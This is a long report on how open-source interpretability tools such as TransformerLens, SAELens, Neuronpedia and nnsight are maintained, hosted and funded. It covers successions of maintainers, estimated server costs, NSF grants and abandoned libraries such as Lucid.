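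In June 2026 the TransformerLens README still linked to SAELens at its old address, under Bloom's personal account. GitHub normally redirects visitors from a repository's old address to its new one, so a maintainer may never notice that a link is out of date.

The delay may be partly because credits also recognise past work, and nobody wants to delete a former colleague's name. Recommended citations change even more slowly. The one for TransformerLens names Nanda and Bloom and is dated 2022, so researchers who use it to cite version 3 give no credit to Meyer, who designed much of that version, or to Larson, who finished it. SAELens has updated its citation, which now names Bloom, Chanin, Tigges and Duong, but this list of contributors over the years does not show who will answer a question today.

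### How the projects found successors

All three successors came to the role through personal contacts. Bloom approached Meyer, Meyer brought in Larson, and Chanin had worked with Bloom on software and research before Nanda encouraged the funding application. Neither Meyer nor Larson mentions a public call for candidates.

This lets a departing maintainer choose someone they trust, which matters because the successor can publish code that thousands of people will run on their own machines. Meyer had seen Larson work on difficult projects, which is better evidence than an application form. But the choice is limited to people the departing maintainer knows, and nobody would make the introduction if that maintainer had no time or inclination to look for someone, or stopped answering messages.

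A volunteer can also work up to the role. *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens* (Duong, 2024) describes fixing faults in the library as a project for an AI safety course. Duong had never contributed to open-source software before, and later became one of SAELens's credited maintainers. Degen was an even more active contributor to TransformerLens, but when Meyer stepped back, Larson became primary maintainer after contributing for only a few months.

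Two of the researchers now have employers with far more money than an independent project. Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Bloom works at a British government institute. As an independent researcher, Bloom had a computing budget of $10,000 a year and thought the work might need two to five times as much. These facts don't establish why either of them stopped being a maintainer. Bloom has since listed reasons to work at the institute, including its influence on policy and its high standards of evidence, but the list was for potential applicants and doesn't explain Bloom's own move. Nanda does not say where Tigges went.

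### Engineers and researchers as maintainers

Two researchers maintained TransformerLens, followed by two software engineers. This change of profession is not a general pattern, since SAELens passed from one researcher to another, but it allows a rough comparison of researchers and engineers as maintainers.

Meyer began with ordinary engineering work that the library had lacked. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and contained 18 classes (the building blocks of the program) in no clear order. Meyer gave each class its own file without requiring anyone to change their existing code. Meyer also separated the tests that check one piece of code in isolation from those that involve several pieces or outside resources. If only the second kind fails, the fault is probably in a connection between the pieces. Most of the changes listed for version 2.0, in a copy of the list kept by Safety, are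 of this sort.

A researcher could have done all this but would have had less reason to. Nanda expected the fellows in MATS to write up their work as academic papers, and reviewing other people's code doesn't lead to a paper. That may help explain the backlog of 2024, although Meyer doesn't say what caused it. On Manifund, Callum McDougall, who used TransformerLens to create a popular interpretability course, called keeping such libraries running well "a neglected and difficult task" and praised how Meyer was doing it.

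The project also lost a maintainer who knew from experience what was missing, since Nanda had written TransformerLens for Nanda's own research. Meyer wrote "I am not a researcher" in the announcement of version 2.0 and expected to need a lot of conversation with users to make up for it, but thought an outsider's perspective had some benefit. One of the most common complaints Meyer heard was about missing models. Conversations are a good way to find out what annoys users, but they are less useful for finding mistakes that users haven't noticed.

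Some mistakes are hard to judge for someone who can program but doesn't know how the model works. In late 2024, for example, a user asked whether TransformerLens had the layers of Google's Gemma 2 in the wrong order. Gemma 2 alternates between layers in which each word can draw on all the preceding text and layers in which it can draw only on nearby words. The question was still open about three months later. A single open issue is weak evidence that the project lacked expertise, since the maintainers may just have been busy.

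TransformerLens can manage with less of that skill than many libraries because its maintainers can test its models against Hugging Face's. If the logits match, the TransformerLens version is probably correct, even if the person running the test could not have written it. Meyer added a tool for this comparison to the development plan in 2024, and Tigges then wrote a notebook for it, which came out with version 2.8.1. Researchers still contributed code while Meyer, an engineer, was in charge. Tigges had already added one of the Gemma 2 models before writing the notebook, and McDougall and Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, sent in small changes.

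SAELens has no such reference, because nobody has a correct list of the features in a language model. Absorption, the flaw that Bloom and Chanin studied, illustrates the difficulty. Bloom describes an SAE feature that responds to words starting with E but misses some, such as "Europe", because a more specific feature for that word has taken over. Clarke and colleagues explain that training encourages this because it rewards the SAE for using few features at once. A maintainer who checked only that the program ran without errors and that its training scores improved could easily miss the problem.

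Chanin's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, provides the missing reference by using artificial data with about 16,000 known features. A researcher can train an SAE on the data and check which of those features it finds. Recognizing the need for the benchmark required understanding how SAEs fail, although an engineer could have written the program. A research background is therefore probably more useful for maintaining SAELens than for maintaining TransformerLens.

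Nanda's comment about Tigges's departure supports having both kinds of people. In it, Nanda praised the engineering of Johnny Lin, Decode's co-founder, in the strongest terms and hoped that Chanin's expertise would complement it. Nanda was equally willing to pay an engineer, and suggested that Meyer apply for a grant, then funded it. Nanda created TransformerLens and leads projects that could benefit from better tools, and disclosed this interest when making the grant to Meyer.

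Decode could put an engineer and a researcher on the same small team. Under Meyer, TransformerLens depended more on researchers outside the project, who helped when they had time. Nanda was still making small fixes in 2024, but had not "been involved for a while" by the time of Meyer's 2025 grant.

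## Keeping a public platform running

SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research, but they need different kinds of support. People who install SAELens run it on their own computers, so a thousand extra users cost Decode almost nothing, and a release stays on PyPI even if nobody updates the code for a year. Neuronpedia is a hosted service, so Decode has to rent servers, storage and processors for it every month, and the site goes down if the payments stop.

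### What the servers do

Neuronpedia consists of several programs, according to the README on ecosyste.ms. A web server sends pages to users' browsers. A database holds the features, the texts that activate them, the explanations and the user accounts. Inference servers run the trained language models on inputs, and other servers generate explanations and compute attribution graphs.

Most visits need only the web server and the database. Each feature has a dashboard, a page that shows the passages where the feature is strongest, the next words it makes more likely, and a short explanation, usually written by a language model. Decode computes all of this in advance, so displaying a dashboard takes little computation. Other requests need a live model. For example, a user can type in a new sentence to see whether a feature responds to it, or "steer" the model by strengthening a feature and reading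 what the model then writes.

To answer within seconds, a large model must already be loaded in the memory of a GPU, a processor suited to neural networks. Each model needs its own inference server, so the cost depends heavily on how many models the site offers. If Decode keeps a model loaded all week, it pays for the whole week, even if only three people use the model.

Decode limits the load on its GPUs. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering because repeating a search would take about ten seconds, or longer if the GPUs were busy (*Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, 2025). The site also limits how often each user can send automated requests. One service introduced in May 2026 allows 120 requests an hour, and Lin and Chanin ask researchers to download features in bulk instead of fetching them one at a time (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Researchers can email Decode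 for a higher limit, which is free. Automated requests reached a record 100,000 a day by June 2025 (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025).

### From a game to a research service

Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons (individual units) of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2. Its data came from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, an earlier collection by Nanda.

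Lin then built a game on top of it. Players read passages that activated a neuron and tried to explain what the neuron responded to, and a language model scored their answers. The game had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin recalled in 2025 that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin had hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately, but came to think the game served only one part of one research question.

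Small grants funded the work during this period. Austin Chen, who had a budget to give away on Manifund, contributed $2,500 for work Lin had already done, and guessed that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. When the game was ready for its public release, a three-month grant was about to run out and Lin was already paying some of the bills. By 9 February 2024 the outside money was gone and Lin was funding the site alone.

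Lin's application to Manifund at that point, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, requested $250,000 for a year, which Lin called close to the minimum. The budget included $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help. The rest was for Lin's rent, insurance and other living costs. Computing was therefore only 14% to 24% of the budget, and most of the money was to support Lin, who ran the site alone and was working more than 70 hours a week on code, design, operations, bug fixes, user requests and grant applications.

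Computing was cheap because the site ran GPT-2 Small on ordinary processors. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL, the largest version, but said it would need a GPU with plenty of memory, "which gets expensive super fast". GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest models now on Neuronpedia have 70 billion or more.

Lin worked with Bloom to put roughly 294,000 features from SAEs that Bloom had trained on GPT-2 Small on the site, where researchers could search and filter them. In early 2024, Lin closed the game and, with Bloom setting the direction, turned Neuronpedia into a service for interpretability researchers. The site added an interface for automated requests in March. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, agreed to fund the project for a year.

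### Decode Research

Bloom and Lin founded Decode Research to build this kind of infrastructure. An early funding request on Manifund lists its team as Bloom, Tigges and Lin. In 2026, after Bloom and Tigges had left, Lin and Chanin wrote most of Neuronpedia's announcements between them, sometimes with outside collaborators.

Decode does not charge users or run advertisements, and in January 2025 it had no plans to make money from the site. It accepts donations, but its donation page shows only one donor, Chanin, so small gifts from users are unlikely to cover much of the cost.

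In 2024, Decode requested a grant to make 40 million dashboards, with explanations, for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It had already made about 20% of them. It planned to spend the whole grant on computing, with nothing for salaries. Unlike a running model, a dashboard needs a GPU only once, when it is made. But research groups keep releasing new SAEs, so this cost also recurs.

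### Joint releases with AI companies

Neuronpedia now regularly hosts interactive versions of other organisations' research. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists eight posts from January to November 2026, and at least six announce work with an AI company or university.

| Announced | Partner | What Neuronpedia added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic and its fellows | Attribution graphs on request |
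| January 2026 | Anthropic | A demonstration of how to keep a chatbot from drifting out of its usual character |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Features for ten Gemma 3 models |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | A viewer for a small model that writes Python code |
| April 2026 | OpenMOSS, at Fudan University | Attribution graphs that include the attention step |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Models that translate activations into English |
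| June 2026 | Anthropic | Pages for 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier text |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The Jacobian lens |
| October 2026 | MIT Media Lab | An experimental interface called Drift Calibrator |

The partner companies give Decode new methods and often the trained models needed to use them. For example, Anthropic trained both of the activation translators that Neuronpedia offered in May 2026. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) also praises the time Anthropic spent helping Decode and other groups understand and implement its circuit-tracing work. This help led to a joint study in which four teams shared the work of training and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Neuronpedia also gets publicity, since Anthropic's circuit-tracing announcement directed readers there to try the method.

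Companies that work with Neuronpedia don't have to build and run a public website for each paper. Anthropic published the code for its activation translators itself but collaborated with Neuronpedia on the interactive version. People can use that version to test the method on their own examples without renting a GPU, and Decode has to keep it working after the launch.

Each launch also takes time from other work. In June 2025 Lin apologised for a backlog of pull requests, saying that the attribution graphs had kept the team busy. In January 2026, when Chanin and colleagues announced a collection of more than 64 million Gemma 3 features, Decode was still processing some of the models and expected to finish in mid-February. For the OpenAI project, Decode had to write a new method of generating explanations, because the existing one produced labels as vague as "snippets of code", and had to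 simplify a set of Python programs so that the model could handle them (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

It is not clear whether any of the companies pay for this. Neuronpedia's front page credits Anthropic as a supporter but doesn't specify whether the support is money, computing or staff time. Neuronpedia's announcements of the joint releases thank the companies for their help but don't mention payment. By contrast, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) thanks Modal, a cloud-computing company, for providing the computing to train two SAEs.

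There is no public evidence that any AI company pays Neuronpedia's hosting bills, though a private arrangement is possible. The best evidence about Google DeepMind is the Gemma Scope request, in which Decode sought the money from donors on Manifund. Nanda, who works for Google DeepMind, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it, but a grant through Manifund is not a payment from Google. Decode's other funders had not given money for this task. The request describes the amount as "pre-agreed" without naming the other party, and Lin at first kept the description short in case Google DeepMind wanted some details kept private.

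### An estimate of the monthly cost

Decode has not published a hosting bill since the one in Lin's 2024 application, when the site ran one tiny model. In June 2026 it was running more than 20 models live. The following is an estimate of what that might cost, using the formula

monthly cost ≈ G × p × 730 + S

where G is the number of GPUs, p is the hourly price of one, 730 is the number of hours in a month, and S covers everything else, mainly web servers and databases.

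The number of GPUs is the hardest figure to guess. Model weights usually take up two bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory, or two GPUs of a common data-centre type that has 80 gigabytes each. Several small models could share one GPU. Compression reduces the memory needed. Neuronpedia has posted versions of its activation translators on Hugging Face that use one byte per parameter, so even the larger one, with 71 billion parameters, just fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A reasonable middle guess is one GPU per model, or 20 in total, with a low guess of 10 and a high guess of 30.

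The estimate assumes that GPU time costs $2 to $4 an hour. Bloom's SAE training cost about $3 an hour in 2024, though prices depend on the type of GPU and the length of the contract. For all other costs, the estimate uses the $3,000 to $5,000 a month from Lin's old budget.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs running all month | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Price per GPU per hour | $2 | $3 | $4 |
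| GPU cost | $14,600 | $43,800 | $87,600 |
| Web servers and databases | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Estimated monthly total | $17,600 | $47,800 | $92,600 |

The middle estimate is about $570,000 a year, more than twice Lin's total budget for 2024. It excludes salaries, new dashboards and fees for the commercial models that write explanations. The true cost could be below even the low estimate if Decode gets free computing, negotiates discounts or turns off idle models. Its new inference software may also have reduced the number of GPUs it needs, although Lin planned to use the extra speed partly to host larger models and raise the limits on requests.

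Storage is a very small part of the total cost. Neuronpedia has more than five terabytes of data, and storing five terabytes costs about $115 a month at an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. A database that responds quickly costs more, but Neuronpedia with dashboards and no live models could probably run for less than a tenth of the middle estimate. If Decode ran short of money, it could turn off steering and live tests and keep the rest of the site online much longer.

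### Opening the code and data

In early 2025 Decode decided to make Neuronpedia open source. The team had written the code for its own use and had been changing the database structure from week to week, so it put most major changes on hold for two months while it reorganised, cleaned up and documented the code.

The release on 31 March included the website, the inference server and the tools for generating explanations. The data covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations.

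Lin's main reason for releasing the code was that Decode's engineers had become a bottleneck. Every collaboration required them to build something new and check it with the researchers. With open code, a research group could write the technical parts of its own project, and Decode could help with the interface and with running it at scale. Groups could also host private copies with their own models and data. Users might hope that the release would also protect them if Neuronpedia closed, though Lin did not present it that way.

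Some of that hope is justified. After a shutdown, researchers who run their own copy could continue, and a new organisation could legally open a replacement the next day. That organisation would still need several things that the release does not provide.

| What a successor needs | What the open release provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | All the main programs, free to reuse | Someone to fix faults and add new methods |
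| Data | Files that anyone can download | A complete copy made before Decode stops paying for storage |
| GPUs | Instructions for running the models | The GPUs themselves |
| Money | Nothing | Perhaps $18,000 to $93,000 a month for a site of the same size, plus salaries |
| Knowledge of the system | Documentation, partly unfinished | Experience of running it for thousands of users |
| The web address | Nothing | Control of neuronpedia.org, so that old links still work |

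Decode publishes the data in an Amazon storage account that someone also has to pay for. If the payments stopped, the public files could disappear along with the site. A university could easily keep a backup, since five terabytes fit on one large hard drive, but it would have to make the copy in advance and update it from time to time. The SAEs are safer because researchers usually upload them to Hugging Face first. Somebody could recompute the dashboards from the SAEs, which would take 30 minutes to a few hours per SAE by the README's estimate. Without a backup, the explanations that people wrote by hand would be permanently lost.

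Even with all the data, a new copy of Neuronpedia cannot immediately replace the original. Lin promised in the announcement that users could set up a custom version in a few clicks, but according to the README, a local database starts empty and has no inference servers, so the user has to import the data and start a server for the model they want. A copy on a personal computer can run only one inference server at a time, which is enough for a researcher who studies a single model but not for a public site with more than 20 models.

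Knowledge of the system may be harder to replace than the hardware. Lin wrote in the announcement that the biggest risk was other people finding the code too poorly documented or organised to use, and listed better guides and tests as the next tasks. More than a year later, in April 2026, the README's instructions for adding new dashboards were still marked as under construction. Researchers had to email Lin to get new data onto the public site. A successor would have to take over this and other manual work, such as raising request limits for individual users.

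However, outsiders have learned parts of the system. By June 2025, Duong had added a function to the inference server and cleaned up some of its code, and two other contributors had added tests and reduced the space the server takes up. The repository had 98 forks in April 2026, but that is weak evidence of how many people could run the whole site, because GitHub counts every copy, including copies people make only to submit a pull request.

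The release therefore protects a laboratory with an engineer and its own GPUs much better than it protects a student who relies on the website to steer a 70-billion-parameter model for free.

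## Tools based in universities and AI companies

Decode has to raise the money for Neuronpedia's servers itself. Many other interpretability tools are developed by people who work for a university or an AI company, and their employer can cover much of the upkeep. A salaried engineer can maintain a library for years without applying for personal grants. The employer may also have large computers or access to someone else's. It can sign contracts and employ people in its own name, whereas Decode does both through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro.

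But the university or company also decides what its employees work on. University researchers need to publish papers, and companies need products or research they can use. When a library no longer helps meet these needs, its developers can move to other work, and its users have no say.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The clearest case of public funding is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the Northeastern University project that produces nnsight. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF, which it is paying in instalments. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists the agreement as running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. It shows that NSF first committed $1,609,400 and had raised the total to $6,191,643 by 12 August 2025, when the record last changed.

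NSF had committed 69% of the announced sum less than a third of the way through the four years, and may have committed more since. The other $2.8 million was not yet guaranteed, because a US agency normally releases later instalments only if it has the money and is satisfied with the project's progress.

NDIF's $9 million grant averages $2.25 million a year over four years, nine times what Lin requested in 2024 to run Neuronpedia for a year. Universities usually keep part of a federal grant for buildings and administration, so the project probably gets less than the full amount. But NDIF's engineers can plan years ahead, whereas Lin's last grant before that request was for three months.

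The award also belongs to Northeastern, not to David Bau, the project's director. If Bau left, the university could ask NSF to approve a new leader, and four of his colleagues already share formal responsibility for the work.

### What the NSF money covers

The agreement covers a shared computing service, the nnsight library and a national training programme. The service is the expensive part. Running a separate copy of a large model for every scientist would cost far too much, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, so NDIF lets many people share one copy.

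A researcher writes an experiment with the nnsight library and marks the values to keep. The library sends the experiment to NDIF's servers, which run it on an already loaded model and return the marked values. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) call this deferred remote execution. Ten laboratories that each ran their own 70-billion-parameter model would need about 20 data-centre GPUs in total, but only two if they took turns on one shared copy.

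The processors are in DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois that is part of NSF's portfolio of research computers. According to HigherGov, Northeastern does not plan to pass any of the award on to other institutions, so NSF probably pays for DeltaAI separately. If so, the service costs more than $9 million in total, and NSF pays nearly all of it.

The training programme consists of online modules, course materials and workshops around the country. Northeastern runs it with a network of 63 universities and colleges that promotes technology in the public interest. NSF asked for the programme because it wants a workforce that understands AI. Volunteer maintainers rarely have time for this kind of work. A website called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code.

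NDIF lists four staff besides the professors. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman is principal software engineer, Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki are research software engineers, and Emma Bortz manages technical outreach. NDIF does not state which of their salaries the NSF award pays, and Northeastern also has philanthropic grants. Three engineers is a large team for this field. TransformerLens has two named maintainers, and Chanin leads SAELens alone.

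The team has released new versions of nnsight steadily. Version 0.5.14 came out in January 2026, and its release notes on GitHub credit the NDIF team and one outside contributor. By late November the library had reached version 0.8.4. An automated job uploaded that version to PyPI, so releases do not depend on one person's password.

The team has also helped with circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia, so Decode would lose some of that help if Northeastern lost the money for its engineers.

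### NSF's conditions and the end of the award

Anyone can install nnsight, but NDIF says only researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the NSF-funded computers. A student without a US affiliation can run an experiment on a small model at home but would need a US collaborator to repeat it on a large model using those computers.

NSF's reasons for supporting NDIF have changed with the government. When NSF announced the grant, its programme director for NDIF, Eleni Miltsakaki, said the project fitted the goals of the White House's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the grant continued. In 2026, NSF presented NDIF as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing and data. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NAIRR as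 aligned with the new administration's AI Action Plan.

Neither of these NSF announcements includes a plan for NDIF after 30 April 2028. NSF intends to turn NAIRR from a pilot into a permanent national service, which might provide processors for longer, but the evidence that the permanent service will include NDIF is weak. NSF's 2026 article describes what NDIF "will provide", although the remote service is already open, so its description of NDIF is probably out of date. NAIRR mainly offers computing, data and training, so Northeastern would still have to find money for salaries.

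If nothing replaced the award, the remote service would shut down first, because it needs processors and staff every day. The library could last longer, but the three engineers who know it best might need other jobs at about the same time.

### pyvene and baukit

Most university software has no grant of this kind. A research group writes it for its own experiments, and the people who maintain it are paid to do research.

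pyvene, the Stanford library for changing activations, is a typical example. PyPI lists 17 releases, starting on 11 January 2024. Fifteen came out in 2024, the year in which its authors presented it at a conference, and two in 2025. The last, version 0.1.8, is from 26 May 2025, and it was still the newest in November 2026.

Work on pyvene's code continued for a while after that release, and ecosyste.ms lists a change on 1 September 2025. The repository then had 17 open issues, a small number that could mean pyvene has few faults or that users have stopped reporting them. By then 17 people had contributed, but one of them had made about 73% of the 476 recorded changes.

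The released version of pyvene predates version 5 of Transformers, which came out in January 2026, so its developers could not have tested it with version 5 before releasing it. It may still work with version 5, since pyvene accepts any PyTorch model and does not need an adapter for each new architecture.

Every pyvene release lists Zhengxuan Wu's Stanford email address as its contact. Unlike nnsight, pyvene did not use PyPI's automated release system for its latest version, so a successor would probably need Wu to hand over access. University addresses often stop working when their owners leave, which can make the handover harder.

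Bau's baukit is even less formal. Its installation instructions list no PyPI package, only a direct install from GitHub, so users get whatever code is there that day. ecosyste.ms dates its last change to 22 February 2024, about ten weeks before the NDIF award began. The index last checked it in January 2025, when it had four open issues.

Bau has not explained the gap, but nnsight does much of the same work and has a paid team, so there was little reason to develop both. baukit may also need less maintenance than most libraries. Its users type the name of the layer they want to examine, so it contains no list of models to update. If a model's developers rename a layer, the user has to type the new name.

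Neither project offers its users any guarantees. This is normal for research code, but others may build on the code as if it came with them. A student choosing a library for a three-year doctorate would learn more from its release dates than from the university's reputation.

### How Lucid ended

Lucid, a library for visualising what neurons respond to, was one of the best-known interpretability tools of the late 2010s. Its repository dates from January 2018, and Google Research announced its release, alongside a paper, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Chris Olah, one of Lucid's main authors, later led interpretability work at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

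The code was in the GitHub account of TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks, but its maintainers were "volunteers who are unable to provide significant technical support", according to a copy of the README on GitHub. A company's name on a repository is therefore poor evidence that the company pays anyone to maintain it.

Google released TensorFlow 2 in 2019 with changes that broke much of the code written for version 1. Lucid stayed on version 1. People could still use it in Colab, Google's free service for running notebooks, by adding a command that switched Colab back to version 1, until Colab dropped that command. In response, one user made a fork that works with TensorFlow 2, but it did not become the official version.

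ecosyste.ms gives 6 February 2023 as the date of the last change to Lucid. The repository is now archived, which means that anyone can read or copy the code but nobody can open an issue or send a pull request. It had 85 open issues and about 4,700 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. pyvene had 800. Popularity didn't save Lucid, since people who bookmark a library do not thereby acquire the time or the authority to maintain it.

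The authors' departures probably contributed to Lucid's closure, though the archived repository contains no explanation. Moving to TensorFlow 2 would have been a large job, and the people best able to do it worked elsewhere. Google had the engineers to do it but apparently wasn't interested. Google also controlled TensorFlow, Colab and the account that held Lucid, so a tool can be vulnerable to upstream changes even when one company owns everything involved.

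Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch and called the result Lucent. In *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!*, Tom Lieberum credits Lim with the first version and describes his own part as documentation and further development. According to the package page, *torch-lucent*, Lucent has no connection with Lucid's authors or with OpenAI's Clarity team, which did the company's interpretability research.

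Lucent has since had similar trouble. In an undated complaint in *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent* on GitHub, a developer who forked Lucent writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works in Colab, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and of Kornia, an image-processing library. ecosyste.ms lists a change to Lucent on 21 March 2025, when 21 issues were open, so Lucent may have been neglected rather than abandoned. PyTorch keeps changing, as TensorFlow did, so a volunteer who rewrites an abandoned library in PyTorch also has to maintain the new version.

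### Captum

Captum is from the same period as Lucid and is still in use. Its maintainers now release new versions less often, about once a year. The piwheels page *captum* lists 12 releases from 3 September 2019 to 17 April 2026, nine by the end of 2022 and three in the following 40 months.

One reason may be that Captum is useful to businesses. When Meta AI (2021) announced version 0.4, it mentioned organisations that want to know whether their models serve their needs. One use suggested in Captum's documentation is telling customers why they are seeing a particular film recommendation. Meta has many recommendation systems, so it had a reason besides goodwill towards researchers to maintain such a library.

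Captum's design also reduces maintenance work because it applies general mathematical methods to any PyTorch model. One method gradually changes an input from a blank to its real value and adds up each part's effect on the output. These methods do not depend on the layer names in models such as Llama or Gemma, so a new language model creates much less work for Captum's maintainers than for TransformerLens's.

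The maintainers have also cut features. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* says that Captum Insights, an interactive viewer for Captum's results, was retired after version 0.8.0. It directs anyone who wants the old code to that version.

It still caused work elsewhere, because PyTorch's own Captum tutorial relied on the viewer. In *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0*, the GitHub user gtsitsik proposed keeping the tutorial on version 0.8.0 and removing an outdated requirement for a plotting library. That would make the tutorial work again, but beginners would learn from an old version of Captum.

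Captum's code is now in PyTorch's GitHub organisation rather than one named after Meta. The package page does not list who pays the current maintainers, so Meta's role in 2019 or 2021 is not evidence that it still funds the work in 2026.

### circuit-tracer after the fellowship

Anthropic's part in circuit-tracer was temporary from the start. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Anthropic researchers Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic credits Decode with connecting the library to Neuronpedia. A fellowship is a good way to get a tool written because fellows have a salary, mentors and a deadline, but it ends after some months, and users keep finding bugs after that.

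Hanna continued working on circuit-tracer, and Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin joined the work for version 0.3.1, which also added dozens of tests. None of the three contributed as an Anthropic employee. According to the library's release notes, version 0.5.0 added support for another type of transcoder in April, with help from an outside contributor. Neuronpedia still credited Hanna with the updates that spring.

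By then the repository was in Decode's GitHub account, which made sense because Neuronpedia depended on the library. Yet in January Chanin and colleagues still called it Anthropic's library. Readers might wrongly assume from this that a rich company was maintaining it.

The installation command in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* is `pip install circuit-tracer`, but the linked source code belongs to a developer called Caerii, not to Decode. The copy may be fine, but someone who uses this command could get different code from the version that Hanna maintains, and might report bugs to the wrong people.

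### Goodfire

Goodfire, a company in San Francisco, sells interpretability as a service. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The $150 million is nearly 17 times NDIF's four-year grant. The investment firm B Capital led the round, which also included Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform from Goodfire, which is funded as a business, for examining what a model has learned, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's researchers use the platform, and its customers include organisations that build their own models. The company was taking on only "a few select design partners", so a student could not sign up for it as they can for Neuronpedia.

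Goodfire shares research on its blog, including articles on predicting what a model will learn from its training data and on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Its researchers also take part in open projects. One of their attribution graphs, for GPT-2 Small, was among the first examples Lin showcased when Neuronpedia began accepting uploads in June 2025. In August 2025, Lin announced a review of circuit-tracing research that Goodfire co-wrote with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Decode.

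These contributions help other researchers but don't save the maintainers of open-source tools much work. Someone still has to turn a published method into code that runs on next year's models. Goodfire's engineers do this for its own platform, but they have no obligation to do it for anyone else. If customers wanted something different, the company could change or close the platform, and its investors would probably expect it to. If it closed, researchers would lose access to Goodfire's servers but could keep any code or weights released under an open licence.

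Goodfire may still be useful to open projects, because a company that depends on an open library has a commercial reason to fix it and can do so without waiting for a grant. There is little public evidence of how much Goodfire does this.

### Who can decide to stop

| Project | Who could end the support | What users would still have |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight and NDIF | NSF, Northeastern or the computing centre in Illinois | The library, on their own machines |
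| pyvene | The Stanford authors | The code and the releases on PyPI |
| baukit | David Bau | The code on GitHub |
| Lucid | Google, which has archived it | Read-only code, and Lucent |
| Captum | Its maintainers and whoever pays them | The code and the releases on PyPI |
| circuit-tracer | Decode and Michael Hanna | The code on GitHub |
| Goodfire's platform | Goodfire's managers and investors | Published research and anything released openly |

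Most of these projects stop being maintained without a clear decision. Pyvene's releases could stop because its authors at Stanford spent their time on something else, and they didn't need to announce it. A public decision helps users more. When Google archived Lucid, newcomers could see that they should look for another tool, though by then TensorFlow 2 had been out for more than three years.

NDIF's grant is known to end in April 2028, so users can plan for that date and Northeastern can apply for a new grant well in advance. But the salaries, the training programme and possibly the access to DeltaAI all depend on one agency, so they could end together.

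A tool is also at greater risk when it needs several institutions at once. NDIF's remote service requires money from NSF, engineers at Northeastern and processors in Illinois, and it would close if it lost any one of them. A library can survive losing a partner much more easily. After Anthropic's fellowship ended, circuit-tracer carried on because Hanna was willing to continue and Decode needed the graphs.

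## Grants and donations that pay for maintenance

Maintainers without support from a university or company depend on grants and donations. Most of their donors worry about the risks of advanced AI and hope better tools will help researchers reduce them. Donors usually pay for a few months or a year at a time, after which the maintainer has to apply again.

### From application to payment

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, published detailed accounts of how it made grants. It pooled money from many donors, and a small committee decided where the money went. Applicants described a project and proposed a budget. The committee turned down some applications without a full review and assigned each of the rest to a member, who could adjust the budget. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, then reviewed the amount. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang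 and colleagues, 2023) gives a median response time of 29 days.

Many successful applicants received a stipend for six months or a year. Logan Smith, an independent researcher whose team worked on SAEs, received $40,000 every six months for two years, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

Later grants depended on the fund's finances as well as the quality of the work. The committee rated applications and funded those above a certain level, the funding bar, which rose when money was short, so a maintainer could be funded one year and turned down the next for equally good work. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still met the bar. The acceptance rate was 37% from January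 2022 to April 2023 and 19% over the next eleven months. The fund also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability because other organisations were now funding it and hiring for it.

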